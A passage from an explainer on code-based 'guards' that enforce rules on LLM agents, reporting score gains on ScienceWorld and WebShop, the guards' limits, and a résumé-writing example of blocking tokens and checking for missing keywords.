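Task scores are better evidence that the guards help. The scores, which range from 0 to 100, rose by 10.1 points on ScienceWorld and 8.0 on WebShop. In a separate ScienceWorld test with GPT-4.1-mini, a message explaining the rule after a violation raised the score by 5.7 points, and also blocking the action increased the gain to 8.6. For Qwen3-8B, the improvement over stating the rule in the prompt was too uncertain to show a benefit.

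Even with the guards, the agent completed only 37% of ScienceWorld tasks, so preventing one kind of mistake did not make it competent. A bad guard can also do harm. When Zhao and colleagues used only failed attempts as evidence, an early WebShop rule would have interfered with 61.4% of successful attempts. The six templates also can't express every rule.

Code handles some of the résumé's failures better than others. A program can block the tokens that would complete "passionate", although the model may then choose an awkward substitute. It can also detect that "Terraform" is missing, but it has to send the draft back to the model to decide where the word belongs and whether the user's work history justifies it.
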